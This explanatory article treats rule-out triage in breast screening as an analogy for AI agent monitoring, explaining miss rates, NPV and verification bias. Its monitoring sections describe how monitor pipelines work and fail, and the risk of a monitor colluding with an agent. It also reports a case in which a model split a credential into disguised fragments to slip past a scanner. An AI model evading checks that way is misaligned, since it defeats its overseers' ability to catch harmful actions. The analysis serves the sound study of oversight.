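# Measuring rare misses in rule-out triage and AI monitoring

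## How rule-out works and how its errors are counted

In rule-out, software examines every medical screening scan first and declares some of them normal, and no doctor looks at those. Companies that build AI systems do something similar with AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and work through long tasks with little supervision. A second AI model, the monitor, reads the record of what each agent did and passes a few suspicious records to people.

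In both rule-out triage and AI monitoring, almost every case is harmless. Fewer than one screening mammogram in a hundred leads to a cancer diagnosis, and AI agents spend most of their time on ordinary work. A system can therefore be right about nearly every case and still miss many of the dangerous ones. Because dangerous cases are so rare, it is hard to confirm that a miss rate is very low. The difficulty is partly one of vocabulary, since several error rates describe the same system and some look far better than others.

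### Rule-out in breast screening

The United States alone performs more than 38 million screening mammograms a year, most of them normal, which makes it attractive to let software take some of the reading. Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography*. Their software uses the X-ray images, the woman's age and, where they exist, her earlier images and the radiologists' earlier assessments. One model analyses each image separately, and a second combines the results into a single probability of cancer for the whole exam. Every exam that scores below a threshold gets the category that US radiologists use for a negative mammogram, and no radiologist reads it. A radiologist reads every other exam as usual.

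Exams below the threshold are cleared, and the rest are flagged. "Flagged" means only that a person will read the exam, and most flagged exams are normal.

Software that assists a radiologist typically uses a threshold that balances its two kinds of error, catching around 85% of cancers and correctly passing around 85% of healthy exams, and the radiologist can correct its mistakes. In rule-out, no radiologist reads the exams the software clears, so developers lower the threshold until nearly all cancers score above it. Pedemonte and colleagues used a separate batch of exams with known outcomes to set two thresholds, one that would send radiologists 99% of the cancers diagnosed within 12 months and a looser one that would send them 97%. They then applied both thresholds to exams that had not been used to build the model.

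At the 99% setting, the software cleared 41.6% of exams in one US dataset, 36.8% in a British one and only 19.5% in a second US dataset, so how much reading it saves a hospital depends on where the scans come from. Performance also differed between two scanner models, probably because the training data included almost four times as many cancers from one as from the other. The team suggested that each site and scanner may need its own threshold.

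Raising the threshold clears more scans but misses more cancers. The 2019 feasibility study *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* used software that scores each exam from 1 to 10. Clearing exams that scored 5 or lower would have cut the reading workload by 47% and missed 7% of the true-positive exams, while clearing only those that scored 1 or 2 would have cut it by 17% and missed 1%. The choice between these thresholds is partly a question of values, and the field has no settled answer. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) described the right way to choose a rule-out threshold as still unclear and proposed a method using 114,229 mammograms from a single site.

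Pedemonte and colleagues used old scans and assumed that radiologists would read the flagged exams the same way they had before. That may not hold once the easy normal exams are gone from the worklist. The company that developed the software also paid for the study. The study is good evidence of how the workflow operates, but weaker evidence of how safe it would be in a clinic.

### Monitoring in the same steps

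With AI agents, the transcript takes the place of the scan. It records the instructions an agent received and what the agent wrote and did. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the usual sequence. A monitor rates each transcript or labels it suspicious or not. People then review the suspicious ones, judge whether the activity is actually concerning and decide how to respond.

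Real pipelines have more layers than this. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, pieced together a generic pipeline from public documents. It starts with an automated monitor, followed by further filters and summaries, then a small human audit that examines a minority of cases in depth. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that monitors at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and that people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues infer from this that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If so, people read about one transcript in every one or two million, whereas a radiologist working with rule-out software still reads more than half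 of the scans.

Numbers like these need a clear definition of "flagged." If a monitor marks a transcript as suspicious but a later filter drops it, no person sees it, so in practice it has been cleared. GovAI criticizes Anthropic's public reporting on this step. Anthropic tests its monitors with made-up harmful transcripts and reports how often the monitors mark them, but it does not report how many pass the filters and reach a reviewer. Since these filters can only remove cases, the whole pipeline's miss rate is at least as high as the first monitor's.

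Some transcripts are never monitored. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that monitors can only catch misbehaviour in the traffic they cover. No person reads the uncovered transcripts either, so an accurate count has to include them with the cleared cases.

A monitor also differs from mammography software in that it is often a language model much like the agent it watches. Pistillo and colleagues note that it may share the agent's blind spots, or even collude with it. Trusted monitoring is meant to address the danger of collusion. Developers who cannot vouch for a strong model use a weaker one to watch it, choosing one they believe is not working against them. This trust concerns only the monitor's intent. A trusted monitor can still miss a great deal, because a weaker model may not understand what a stronger one is doing.

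### Review before the action and review after it

In screening, the scan is read before anyone decides what to do about the patient. If a scan is wrongly cleared, the harm develops slowly as the cancer grows. Developers of AI agents can check an action before or after it takes effect, and the large companies do both.

GovAI calls review "offline" when it happens after the agent has acted. Offline review doesn't slow the agent down, and the monitor can use the whole transcript, but by then the agent may already have deleted a database. Pistillo and colleagues recount an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, yet 2.5 hours passed before the company killed the run. That was quick compared with the sweep described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts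 to find four models*, in which the company flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and found, in August, an incident from January.

Delay also matters when a reviewer is already examining an action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that if the agent keeps working while it waits for a verdict, later steps may already have built on the action by the time the reviewer rejects it. Carlucci and colleagues found that delay can make an otherwise sound intervention ineffective.

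Checking beforehand avoids this but causes some interruptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check for the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks its user for permission before it runs commands or changes files, and users approve 93% of the requests, often without much attention. In auto mode, a classifier running on a separate model, Sonnet 4.6, decides instead. Harmless operations such as reading files skip the check, as do edits inside the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through a fast yes-or-no filter, and anything it blocks gets a second, slower check. If the second check also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and tries something else. A person is brought in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*,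 auto mode is now the standard setting on several of the company's plans.

Checking each action has its own weakness, because a harmful plan can consist of harmless-looking steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from internal use. A scanner blocked a model's action because it contained an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the complete string never appeared in what the scanner checked. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it for the user to review. This arrangement falls between the other two, because some steps have already happened when the session pauses, but the agent does not go on to the next one.

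Any table of errors counts a harmful transcript as caught even if a reviewer reads it a week after the damage was done. An offline monitor's sensitivity therefore measures how much harm the developer finds out about, while a blocking check's sensitivity measures how much harm it stops.

### One table, six measures

Suppose software screens 10,000 scans, 80 of which show cancer, and clears 6,000 of them, including 8 of the 80. Having 80 cancers in 10,000 scans is realistic. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (Lång, Dustler and colleagues, 2020) analysed 9,581 exams from a Swedish trial, with 68 cancers that screening had detected.

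| | Cleared | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| No cancer | 5,992 | 3,928 | 9,920 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

All the measures come from dividing one number in this table by another. For a monitor, read "harmful transcript" for "cancer".

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all cases that are dangerous | 80 / 10,000 = 0.8% |
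| Sensitivity | share of dangerous cases that are flagged | 72 / 80 = 90% |
| Miss rate | share of dangerous cases that are cleared | 8 / 80 = 10% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless cases that are flagged | 3,928 / 9,920 = 39.6% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | share of cleared cases that are harmless | 5,992 / 6,000 = 99.87% |
| False omission rate | share of cleared cases that are dangerous | 8 / 6,000 = 0.13% |

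Sensitivity and the miss rate add up to 100%, and so do NPV and the false omission rate. Engineers often call sensitivity "recall" and the miss rate the "false-negative rate".

The miss rate and the false omission rate have the same numerator, the 8 cancers that were cleared, but different denominators. The miss rate is P(cleared | cancer), the probability that a scan is cleared given that it shows a cancer. The false omission rate is P(cancer | cleared), the probability that a scan shows a cancer given that it was cleared. A hospital could truthfully announce either that only one cleared scan in 750 shows a cancer or that the software clears one cancer in ten. The first sounds much better, mainly because cancer is rare.

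A false-positive rate of 39.6% is far more tolerable in rule-out than in a test that sends people to surgery, because a false positive in rule-out only leads to an ordinary reading by a radiologist, which would have happened without the software. A check that blocks an agent's actions can tolerate far fewer false positives, since each one interrupts legitimate work. Anthropic's fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, because it cleared some correctly flagged dangerous actions along with the false alarms.

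Those figures also show that a published error rate may describe only one row of the table. Anthropic measured the miss rate on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and the false-positive rate on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. Neither collection gives the prevalence of dangerous actions, so nobody can work out from these rates what share of the allowed actions is dangerous.

The top row also depends on which cancers are counted, so Pedemonte and colleagues report two kinds of sensitivity. "Relative" sensitivity counts only the cancers that radiologists had originally caught. At the 99% setting, the software kept 95 of 95, 322 of 322 and 550 of 552 of these in the three datasets. "Absolute" sensitivity also counts cancers that the radiologists had missed and that came to light later. The team notes that relative sensitivity can be 100% when absolute sensitivity is 97%. The relative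 figure shows whether rule-out would lose cancers that the present system finds. That is worth knowing, but a perfect score doesn't mean that the cleared pile is free of cancer.

A hospital using this software would know that it had cleared 6,000 scans and flagged 4,000, and that its radiologists had found 72 cancers among the flagged scans (fewer, if they overlooked some). It would not know that the cleared scans included another 8 cancers. If they included none, the miss rate would be zero. If they included 40, the miss rate would be 36%, but the NPV would still be above 99%. The hospital could not tell these situations apart on the day of the screening. Checking a few cleared scans by hand may not reveal the misses. With 8 cancers among the 6,000, a radiologist who checked 100 scans at random would find no cancer about seven times out of eight.

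## Why a high negative predictive value can hide missed cancers

The hospital in the example above would have had an NPV above 99% whether it had cleared no cancers or 40. A derivation shows why.

Start with N cases. N times the prevalence is the number of dangerous cases, and that number times the miss rate is how many of them the system clears. N times the share cleared is the number of cleared cases of both kinds. Dividing the dangerous cleared cases by all the cleared cases gives the false omission rate, and N cancels:

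false omission rate = prevalence × miss rate ÷ share cleared

NPV = 1 − false omission rate

In the earlier example this is 0.8% × 10% ÷ 60%, or 0.13%, which leaves an NPV of 99.87%.

The miss rate cannot exceed 100%, so the top of the fraction cannot exceed the prevalence. As dangerous cases become rarer, the top shrinks towards zero whatever the miss rate. The bottom doesn't, because nearly all cleared cases are harmless and harmless cases remain common. NPV therefore approaches 100% for good and bad systems alike. The table gives the NPV of three systems that each clear 60% of harmless cases and differ only in their miss rates.

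| Prevalence | Misses 10% | Misses 50% | Misses all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.0% | 82.8% | 70.6% |
| 1% | 99.83% | 99.17% | 98.34% |
| 0.1% | 99.983% | 99.917% | 99.833% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99998% | 99.99992% | 99.99983% |

When 20% of cases are dangerous, negative predictive value (NPV) clearly distinguishes a bad system from a good one. But at a prevalence of one in a thousand, a system that misses every dangerous case has an NPV of 99.83%, the same as a system that misses a tenth of them at a prevalence of one in a hundred.

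For a monitor of AI agents the effect can be extreme. Suppose that one transcript in a million is harmful and the monitor clears everything. Its miss rate is 100% and its NPV is 99.9999%. The company could switch the monitor off and keep the NPV. At the 50 to 100 million transcripts a week that Pistillo and colleagues inferred for Anthropic's most-used internal platform, that prevalence would mean 50 to 100 harmful transcripts a week, none of them found. (The one in a million is only for illustration. Nobody has published the real figure.)

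### The same rule in two kinds of clinic

A well-documented example of prevalence changing the false omission rate comes from emergency medicine. Doctors who suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, use checklists to decide which patients can go without further tests. In *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, Geersing, Takada and colleagues (2022) pooled 23 studies with 35,248 patients to estimate the checklists' "failure rate", which is the false omission rate, or the share of cleared patients who did have a clot.

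Among people who had come to an emergency department on their own, about 7% of those suspected of having a clot had one, and one checklist missed clots in 1.12% of the patients it cleared. Among patients whom another doctor had referred to hospital, about 20% had a clot, and the checklist missed clots in 6.01% of those it cleared. Its sensitivity was slightly higher in the referred patients, at 97.6% against 95.7%. But clots were nearly three times as common in that group, and the checklist cleared only 10% of patients instead of 21%, so missed clots made up a larger share of the cleared patients despite the higher sensitivity.

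This also makes it risky to apply one field's acceptable error rate to another. Geersing and colleagues say the generally accepted standard for ruling out clots is a failure rate of around 1% to 2%, since even a normal CT scan has a failure rate of about that size. In breast screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, a hospital would meet that standard if it cleared every woman without reading any scans. The International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis has proposed a threshold that changes with prevalence, but only for planning studies.

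### Clearing at random as a yardstick

A system that clears cases at random has an NPV of 100% minus the prevalence, however many cases it clears. If it clears 60% of cases, it clears about 60% of the dangerous ones too. The miss rate then equals the share of cases cleared, so the two cancel in the formula for the false omission rate, leaving only the prevalence. *Flow Cytometric Analyses of Lymphocyte Markers in Immune Oncology*, a guidance document for laboratory tests, uses the same NPV as a benchmark, above which a test might be a good one.

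Doing better than a lottery is a low standard, so it is more informative to divide the false omission rate by the prevalence. This ratio compares the risk of cancer in a cleared case with the risk in an average case. By the formula, it equals the miss rate divided by the share of cases cleared. In the earlier example it is 10% ÷ 60%, so a cleared scan was one-sixth as likely as an average scan to show a cancer.

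Bernstein and colleagues published enough counts to calculate all of this for real scans. Of their 114,229 mammograms, 864 (0.76%) came from women who had a confirmed breast cancer within 12 months. An open-source model called Mirai gave each mammogram a risk score, and the software would clear any scan that scored below a set threshold. The team compared thresholds of 0.20 and 0.05.

| | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.05 |
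|---|---|---|
| Scans cleared | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| Cancers among them | 223 | 49 |
| NPV | 99.74% | 99.88% |
| NPV of clearing as many at random | 99.24% | 99.24% |
| Cancers expected if cleared at random | 645 | 311 |
| Miss rate | 26% | 6% |

At a setting of 0.20, the software clears more than a quarter of all the cancers, yet its NPV is 99.74%. Choosing the same number of cases at random would have cleared almost three times as many cancers, but the NPV would have been only half a percentage point lower. Even software that cleared all 864 cancers would have an NPV of 98.99% at this setting. Every possible result therefore falls between 98.99% and 100%, and a reader who doesn't know this will think any NPV in that range is good.

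Moving the threshold to 0.05 raises NPV by 0.14 percentage points. The miss rate falls from 26% to 6%.

The 0.20 threshold maximises Youden's J, a standard statistic equal to sensitivity plus specificity (the share of harmless cases that the software clears) minus one. Bernstein and colleagues call the threshold mathematically optimal, which is true by that formula. But J weights a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity equally, and in this dataset the first is about 9 cancers while the second is about 1,130 healthy scans. Maximising J therefore means accepting one more missed cancer for every 131 normal scans that radiologists no longer have to read. Few screening programmes would state that trade-off as their policy. Bernstein and colleagues don't recommend it either, and present both thresholds as illustrations of a method.

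### Which cleared cancers are extra misses

Rule-out isn't responsible for the whole 26%, because radiologists would have missed some of those cancers anyway. Of the 223 cancers that the software cleared at 0.20, there were 82 for which radiologists reading the scans in ordinary practice had not recalled the woman for more tests. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports a similar overlap from another study, in which radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers that the software missed.

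Bernstein and colleagues use three versions of the false omission rate. All three divide by the number of cleared scans, but they differ in which cancers they count.

- The gross rate counts every cancer in the cleared pile. It is the ordinary false omission rate: 223 of 85,220, or 0.26%.
- The net rate leaves out cancers that radiologists had missed too. That leaves 141 of 85,220, or 0.17%.
- The adjusted rate also gives credit for cancers that radiologists might newly find among the flagged scans, because they have fewer scans to read and a higher proportion of them show cancer.

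The net rate measures the right thing, but it has the same weakness as the gross rate because its denominator is still a very large number of scans, most of them cancer-free. Dividing by cancers is more informative. In ordinary practice, radiologists caught 716 of the 864 cancers. Rule-out at 0.20 would miss 141 of those 716, or 20%, and rule-out at 0.05 would miss 30, or 4%.

The adjusted rate produces the paper's most attractive result, an estimate of no additional missed cancers with 36% fewer scans to read. At the 0.05 threshold, the software flags 129 cancers that radiologists had missed. If radiologists now caught 30% of these, they would find about 39 more cancers, which would more than offset the 30 lost to rule-out. The estimate depends entirely on the 30% figure, which Bernstein and colleagues say is hypothetical, with the true rate unknown. The next table shows how much the estimate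 changes with this figure.

| | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers lost that radiologists had caught | 141 | 30 |
| Flagged cancers that radiologists had missed | 66 | 129 |
| Extra missed cancers if radiologists now catch none of these | 141 | 30 |
| If they catch 10% | 134 | 17 |
| If they catch 30% | 121 | 9 fewer than before |
| If they catch all of them | 75 | 99 fewer than before |

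At a threshold of 0.05, the software loses 30 cancers and leaves 129 that radiologists could gain, so they must find 23% of those to break even. Below that, rule-out misses more cancers than ordinary practice does. At 0.20, it misses more under any assumption, because the software loses 141 cancers and leaves only 66 to be gained. In the paper's full table of thresholds, the crossover comes when about 60% of scans are cleared. Beyond that point, radiologists could not make up the loss even if they caught every flagged cancer.

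Earlier research suggests that readers flag more abnormal images when abnormal images are more common, so some gain is plausible, but 23% seems too much to expect at a threshold of 0.05. Radiologists still read 64% of the scans at that threshold, and the prevalence of cancer among those scans rises only from 0.76% to 1.1%. At 0.20, prevalence among flagged scans reaches 2.2%, but the gain there cannot cover the loss. Some of the 129 cancers may also have been invisible on the scan, since the count includes every cancer found within a year of a scan that radiologists passed as normal. Radiologists who become quicker to suspect cancer will also recall more healthy women. Bernstein and colleagues propose a study in which the same radiologists read scans with and without rule-out at several thresholds. Until someone runs it, the safest interpretation of the 0.05 result is that rule-out loses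 30 cancers and gains an unknown number.

### The argument for predictive values

Regulators' own scientists have argued for using NPV, but their argument concerns a different comparison, for which it is sound.

*Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) was written mostly by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software. It starts from the usual way of testing rule-out, a simulation on old scans like the one Pedemonte and colleagues ran, which keeps the radiologists' original readings of the flagged scans. A woman counts as recalled only if the software flags her scan and the radiologist had recalled her. Because the software can remove recalls but never add them, sensitivity can only fall or stay the same, and specificity can only rise or stay the same. When sensitivity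 falls and specificity rises, the researcher can't tell from these two measures alone whether the software is better overall.

We can sometimes tell whether a new workflow is better from its predictive values, calculated for the software and radiologist together. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recalled women who have cancer. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of women not recalled who are free of it, whether the software or a radiologist cleared them. If both improve, the new workflow is better, and this can happen even when sensitivity has dropped slightly. More outcomes therefore count as a clear improvement, which gives the comparison more statistical power.

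In practice, NPV has very little room to improve. Fan and colleagues apply their test to a US study by Yala and colleagues of 26,540 mammograms, in which radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 93.5%. The workflow's NPV rises only if specificity grows by a larger proportion than the miss rate does. Specificity cannot exceed 100%, so it can grow by at most 7%. NPV must therefore fall if the miss rate rises from 9.4% to more than about 10.05%. When the software cleared 19.3% of scans, sensitivity was 90.1% and specificity was 94.2%. PPV rose and NPV fell, and Fan and colleagues concede that this comparison is also ambiguous.

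NPV is also hard to calculate in practice, because screening programmes often don't know which of the women who were never recalled had cancer.

Their second proposal is expected utility, which puts a price on each kind of error. Earlier work by Abbey and colleagues had estimated that US screening treats one detected cancer as worth about 162 avoided false recalls. The estimate comes from the behaviour of radiologists. If experienced radiologists already strike the best balance, then the number of extra false recalls they accept to catch one more cancer reveals the exchange rate. Fan and colleagues use it to merge the two errors into one score:

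score = sensitivity − [(1 − prevalence) ÷ (162 × prevalence)] × share of healthy women recalled

Radiologists alone scored 0.850 on the US data. The score was almost unchanged, at 0.851, when the software cleared 19.3% of scans, but it fell to 0.835 when the software cleared 30% and to 0.793 when it cleared half. No threshold gave a statistically significant improvement, and the losses became statistically significant only when the software cleared more than 30% of scans.

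A version of this score can be calculated from just the number of women recalled and the number of cancers found, which every screening programme has. Fan and colleagues could therefore apply it to a Norwegian study by Larsen and colleagues for which NPV could not be calculated. Because European radiologists recall fewer women, Fan and colleagues estimated a separate exchange rate for Europe, of 111 avoided false recalls to one missed cancer. Per 10,000 women, clearing half the scans would miss about 3 cancers and spare about 107 women a false recall. At that rate, sparing 107 women makes up for only about one missed cancer, so the harm would outweigh the benefit.

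The same calculation can be applied to Bernstein's data, counting 162 avoided recalls as equal to one missed cancer. At the 0.05 threshold, rule-out would have spared 2,444 healthy women a recall, which offsets about 15 of the 30 cancers it would have missed. At 0.20, it would have spared 5,803, which offsets about 36 of the 141 missed. Neither calculation includes the radiologists' time saved, which is the main reason for wanting rule-out. Fan and colleagues suggest that this saving might compensate for a small drop in utility.

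Bernstein and colleagues object that the exchange rate is hard to define and harder to justify, economically or ethically. They also object that the method doesn't account for radiologists changing how they read once the software has removed some of the scans. Fan and colleagues accept that radiologists would adjust, and treat their score as a lower bound for that reason. The objection to the exchange rate seems less serious. Any choice of threshold implies some exchange rate, as Youden's J does with its 131 normal scans, and it is better to state the rate openly so people can debate it.

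### A near-perfect NPV in the news

In September 2025 Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared radiologists with Transpara, a commercial program that sorts scans into low, intermediate and elevated risk. They used 26,693 digital mammograms and a smaller set of three-dimensional ones. The trade press led with the software's NPV. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* called the NPV near-perfect and also printed the sensitivities, which were used to calculate the miss rates in this table.

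| Digital mammograms | NPV | Miss rate | Share flagged or recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 99.9% | 11.4% | 7.2% |
| Software, flagging elevated risk only | 99.8% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Software, flagging intermediate and elevated risk | 99.9% | 6.0% | 41.8% |

The software setting that missed a quarter of the cancers had a negative predictive value (NPV) only a tenth of a percentage point lower than the setting that missed one in seventeen. The radiologists had the same published NPV as the more cautious software setting, although they missed nearly twice the share of cancers. The published rates imply a prevalence of roughly 0.6%, so ruling out patients at random would have given an NPV of about 99.4%.

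Chen and colleagues base their case for the software on more than NPV. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports that the cancers the software missed tended to be small and had not spread microscopically to the lymph nodes. The team concluded that radiologists can probably trust a low-risk result where women are screened every year. The argument has merit, because a small cancer caught at the next screen does less harm than an advanced one, and no rate in this section distinguishes between them. But it applies to the low-risk group, and so to the setting with a 6% miss rate. It also concerns radiologists who look at the scan with the software's opinion beside them, whereas in rule-out nobody looks at the scan.

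Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) quotes the team's warning that strategies to deal with false positives are "urgently needed". In rule-out triage, though, a flagged scan only gets the reading it would have had anyway, so software that flags 41.8% of scans would still save radiologists from reading the other 58.2%.

### What NPV tells one cleared patient

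A woman whose scan the software has cleared wants to know how likely it is that she has cancer, which is the false omission rate, rather than what share of all cancers the software misses. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* makes this point in favour of predictive values generally, because sensitivity starts from people known to be ill, whereas a doctor starts from a test result and has to work out whether the patient is ill.

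In Bernstein's data, the average woman had a 1 in 132 chance of a cancer diagnosis within the year. If the software cleared her at the 0.05 threshold, her chance was 1 in 839, and at the 0.20 threshold it was 1 in 382. It was 1 in 705 for a woman whose scan a radiologist had read as normal. The software at 0.05 cleared the easiest 36% of scans, while radiologists cleared 91%, so these figures don't show that it reads scans better than a radiologist.

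A woman cleared by triage might also ask what she loses because no radiologist reads her scan. The net rate measures that loss. Of the women cleared at the 0.05 threshold, a radiologist would have caught a cancer in 1 in 1,371 and recalled 1 in 17 for a cancer they did not have. Some women would gladly accept the risk of a false recall to avoid the risk of a missed cancer and others would not, but these are the right rates for making that choice.

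An NPV is an average over all the cleared scans. Among the scans with the lowest scores, up to 0.02, there were 3 cancers in 11,287, or 1 in 3,762. Among those only just cleared, with scores between 0.04 and 0.05, there were 18 in 7,561, or 1 in 420. The counts are small, but the difference is ninefold. A letter that gave both groups of women the same NPV of 99.88% would overstate the risk for the first group and understate it for the second. NPV also depends on the population. According to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, the makers of Transpara expect screening to detect 0.25 cancers per 1,000 low-risk scans, or 1 in 4,000. Chen and colleagues found an NPV of 99.9% for the same category, which means at least 1 cancer in 2,000 scans, even allowing for rounding. Part of the gap may come from counting, since Chen and colleagues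 included every cancer in a state registry within a year, not just those that screening detected.

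## How anyone learns that a cleared case was dangerous

The table in the earlier example of 10,000 scans listed the 8 cancers the software missed, but a real hospital has to discover its misses. It can count one only if something later shows that the woman had cancer. The reference standard is whatever settles whether she did. For a flagged scan, this is usually a biopsy. No doctor would biopsy thousands of women whose scans look normal, so screening programmes have to learn about cleared scans in other ways.

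During a study, researchers can have radiologists read the cleared scans too. This gives an answer quickly, but it doesn't reveal cancers that the radiologists also miss. Researchers can also wait and then check a cancer registry, a database of every cancer diagnosis in a country or region, for cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the woman's next screen was due. These interval cancers include some that both the software and the radiologists missed.

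The most demanding method is a randomised trial, which assigns women by chance to the new way of reading scans or the old one and compares the number of interval cancers in the two groups. Nobody has to work out which cleared scans were mistakes. The groups start out alike and the registry covers both equally, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the reading.

The last two methods need complete records. *Optimising screening intervals and BI-RADS management pathways in ultrasound-based breast cancer screening*, a study from Shenzhen, China, could not report any interval cancers because the screening database was not fully linked to registry or hospital records. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study, found gaps in local databases and had to add known interval cancers until each screening service's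 rate matched the one reported nationally.

### Verification bias

Doctors check flagged cases far more often than cleared ones, so they find most of the false alarms but only some of the misses. This is called verification bias, and it makes sensitivity look higher than it is. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer.

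| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who have a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Cancers expected if everyone had a biopsy | 67 | 50 |

Biopsies found 55 cancers, and the scan had been abnormal in 50 of them, which suggests a sensitivity of 91% and a miss rate of 9%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy. If the other 360 had cancer at the same rate, about 50 patients with normal scans had cancer in total. The sensitivity is then 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the miss rate is 43%.

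This correction assumes that the 40 patients were typical of everyone with a normal scan. If their doctors had ordered biopsies because of a lump, the true number of misses would be lower than 50. The correction also depends on very few people. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% with two cancers among the 40 biopsies, 87% with one, and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which one missed case would have lowered to 70%. The correction is least reliable for good screening tests, where it is most needed, because they produce few known misses.

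Mammography studies usually check cleared women against a weaker reference standard than the one used for women recalled for more tests. Recalled women get a biopsy, while the rest are followed to see whether cancer appears later. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification and gives an example from a study of blood clots in the lungs. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive X-ray test. The researchers judged the other 74 to be free of clots because no sign of one appeared later.

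Waiting can make the count of misses too low or too high. The count may leave out a slow-growing cancer that the scan missed but that causes no symptoms during the follow-up, and it may include a fast-growing cancer that started after the scan.

### A million mammograms in Norway

In the largest of these studies, the result depends greatly on the choice of reference standard. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran Vara, a commercial program, on scans taken between 2004 and 2021 by BreastScreen Norway, which invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. Two radiologists had read each scan independently and found 5,977 cancers. The cancer registry added 1,812 interval cancers, which doctors had diagnosed within 24 months of a negative screen or between 6 and 24 months after a false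 alarm.

The team ranked the scans by the software's suspicion score and asked what would have happened if the software had cleared the lowest-scoring 50%, 70%, 80% or 90%. The table's last column is calculated from their counts.

| Share cleared | Screen-detected cancers missed | Interval cancers missed | All cancers missed | NPV, counting all cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) | 363 (4.7%) | 99.93% |
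| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) | 732 (9.4%) | 99.90% |
| 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 838 (46.3%) | 1,038 (13.3%) | 99.87% |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) | 1,539 (19.8%) | 99.83% |

With 70% of scans cleared, the miss rate is 1.8% counting only the cancers that radiologists found, and 9.4% counting interval cancers as well. Including interval cancers lowers NPV only slightly, from 99.98% to 99.90%. Clearing 70% of the scans at random would have given an NPV of 99.23%.

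Two radiologists had already cleared the 625 interval cancers, so only the 107 would have been extra misses, the kind that the net false omission rate counts. If every interval cancer is a miss, the existing programme caught 76.7% of cancers, and rule-out would have lowered that to just over 75%. That is a small drop for 70% less reading. But the 1.8% leaves out every cancer that the radiologists overlooked, as does the relative sensitivity that Pedemonte and colleagues reported.

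The cancers that the narrow count leaves out were also more dangerous. The invasive tumours among the 625 had a median diameter of 16 mm, compared with 10 mm among the 107, and 39% were of the most abnormal grade, compared with 17%. Not all of the 107 were subtle. Both radiologists had given 12 of them at least an intermediate level of suspicion, and Hovda and colleagues think the software should most likely have scored those higher.

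A hospital might not reproduce these results exactly. The team set each threshold by ranking the same scans it was studying, so the software cleared exactly 70% of them. A hospital must set its threshold before it sees the scans, so the share cleared could differ from 70%.

A software update can look like an improvement under one reference standard but not under another. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara, the program in the Los Angeles study. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. The share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. A buyer who saw only the results for screen-detected cancers would expect the newer version to miss fewer interval cancers too.

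### Whether an interval cancer is a miss

The 9.4% overstates the software's errors if some interval cancers were not visible on the scan. Radiologists can check this by re-examining the old images once they know where the tumour was. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a review of 46 interval cancers from Bergen. The women had been screened with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a three-dimensional image.

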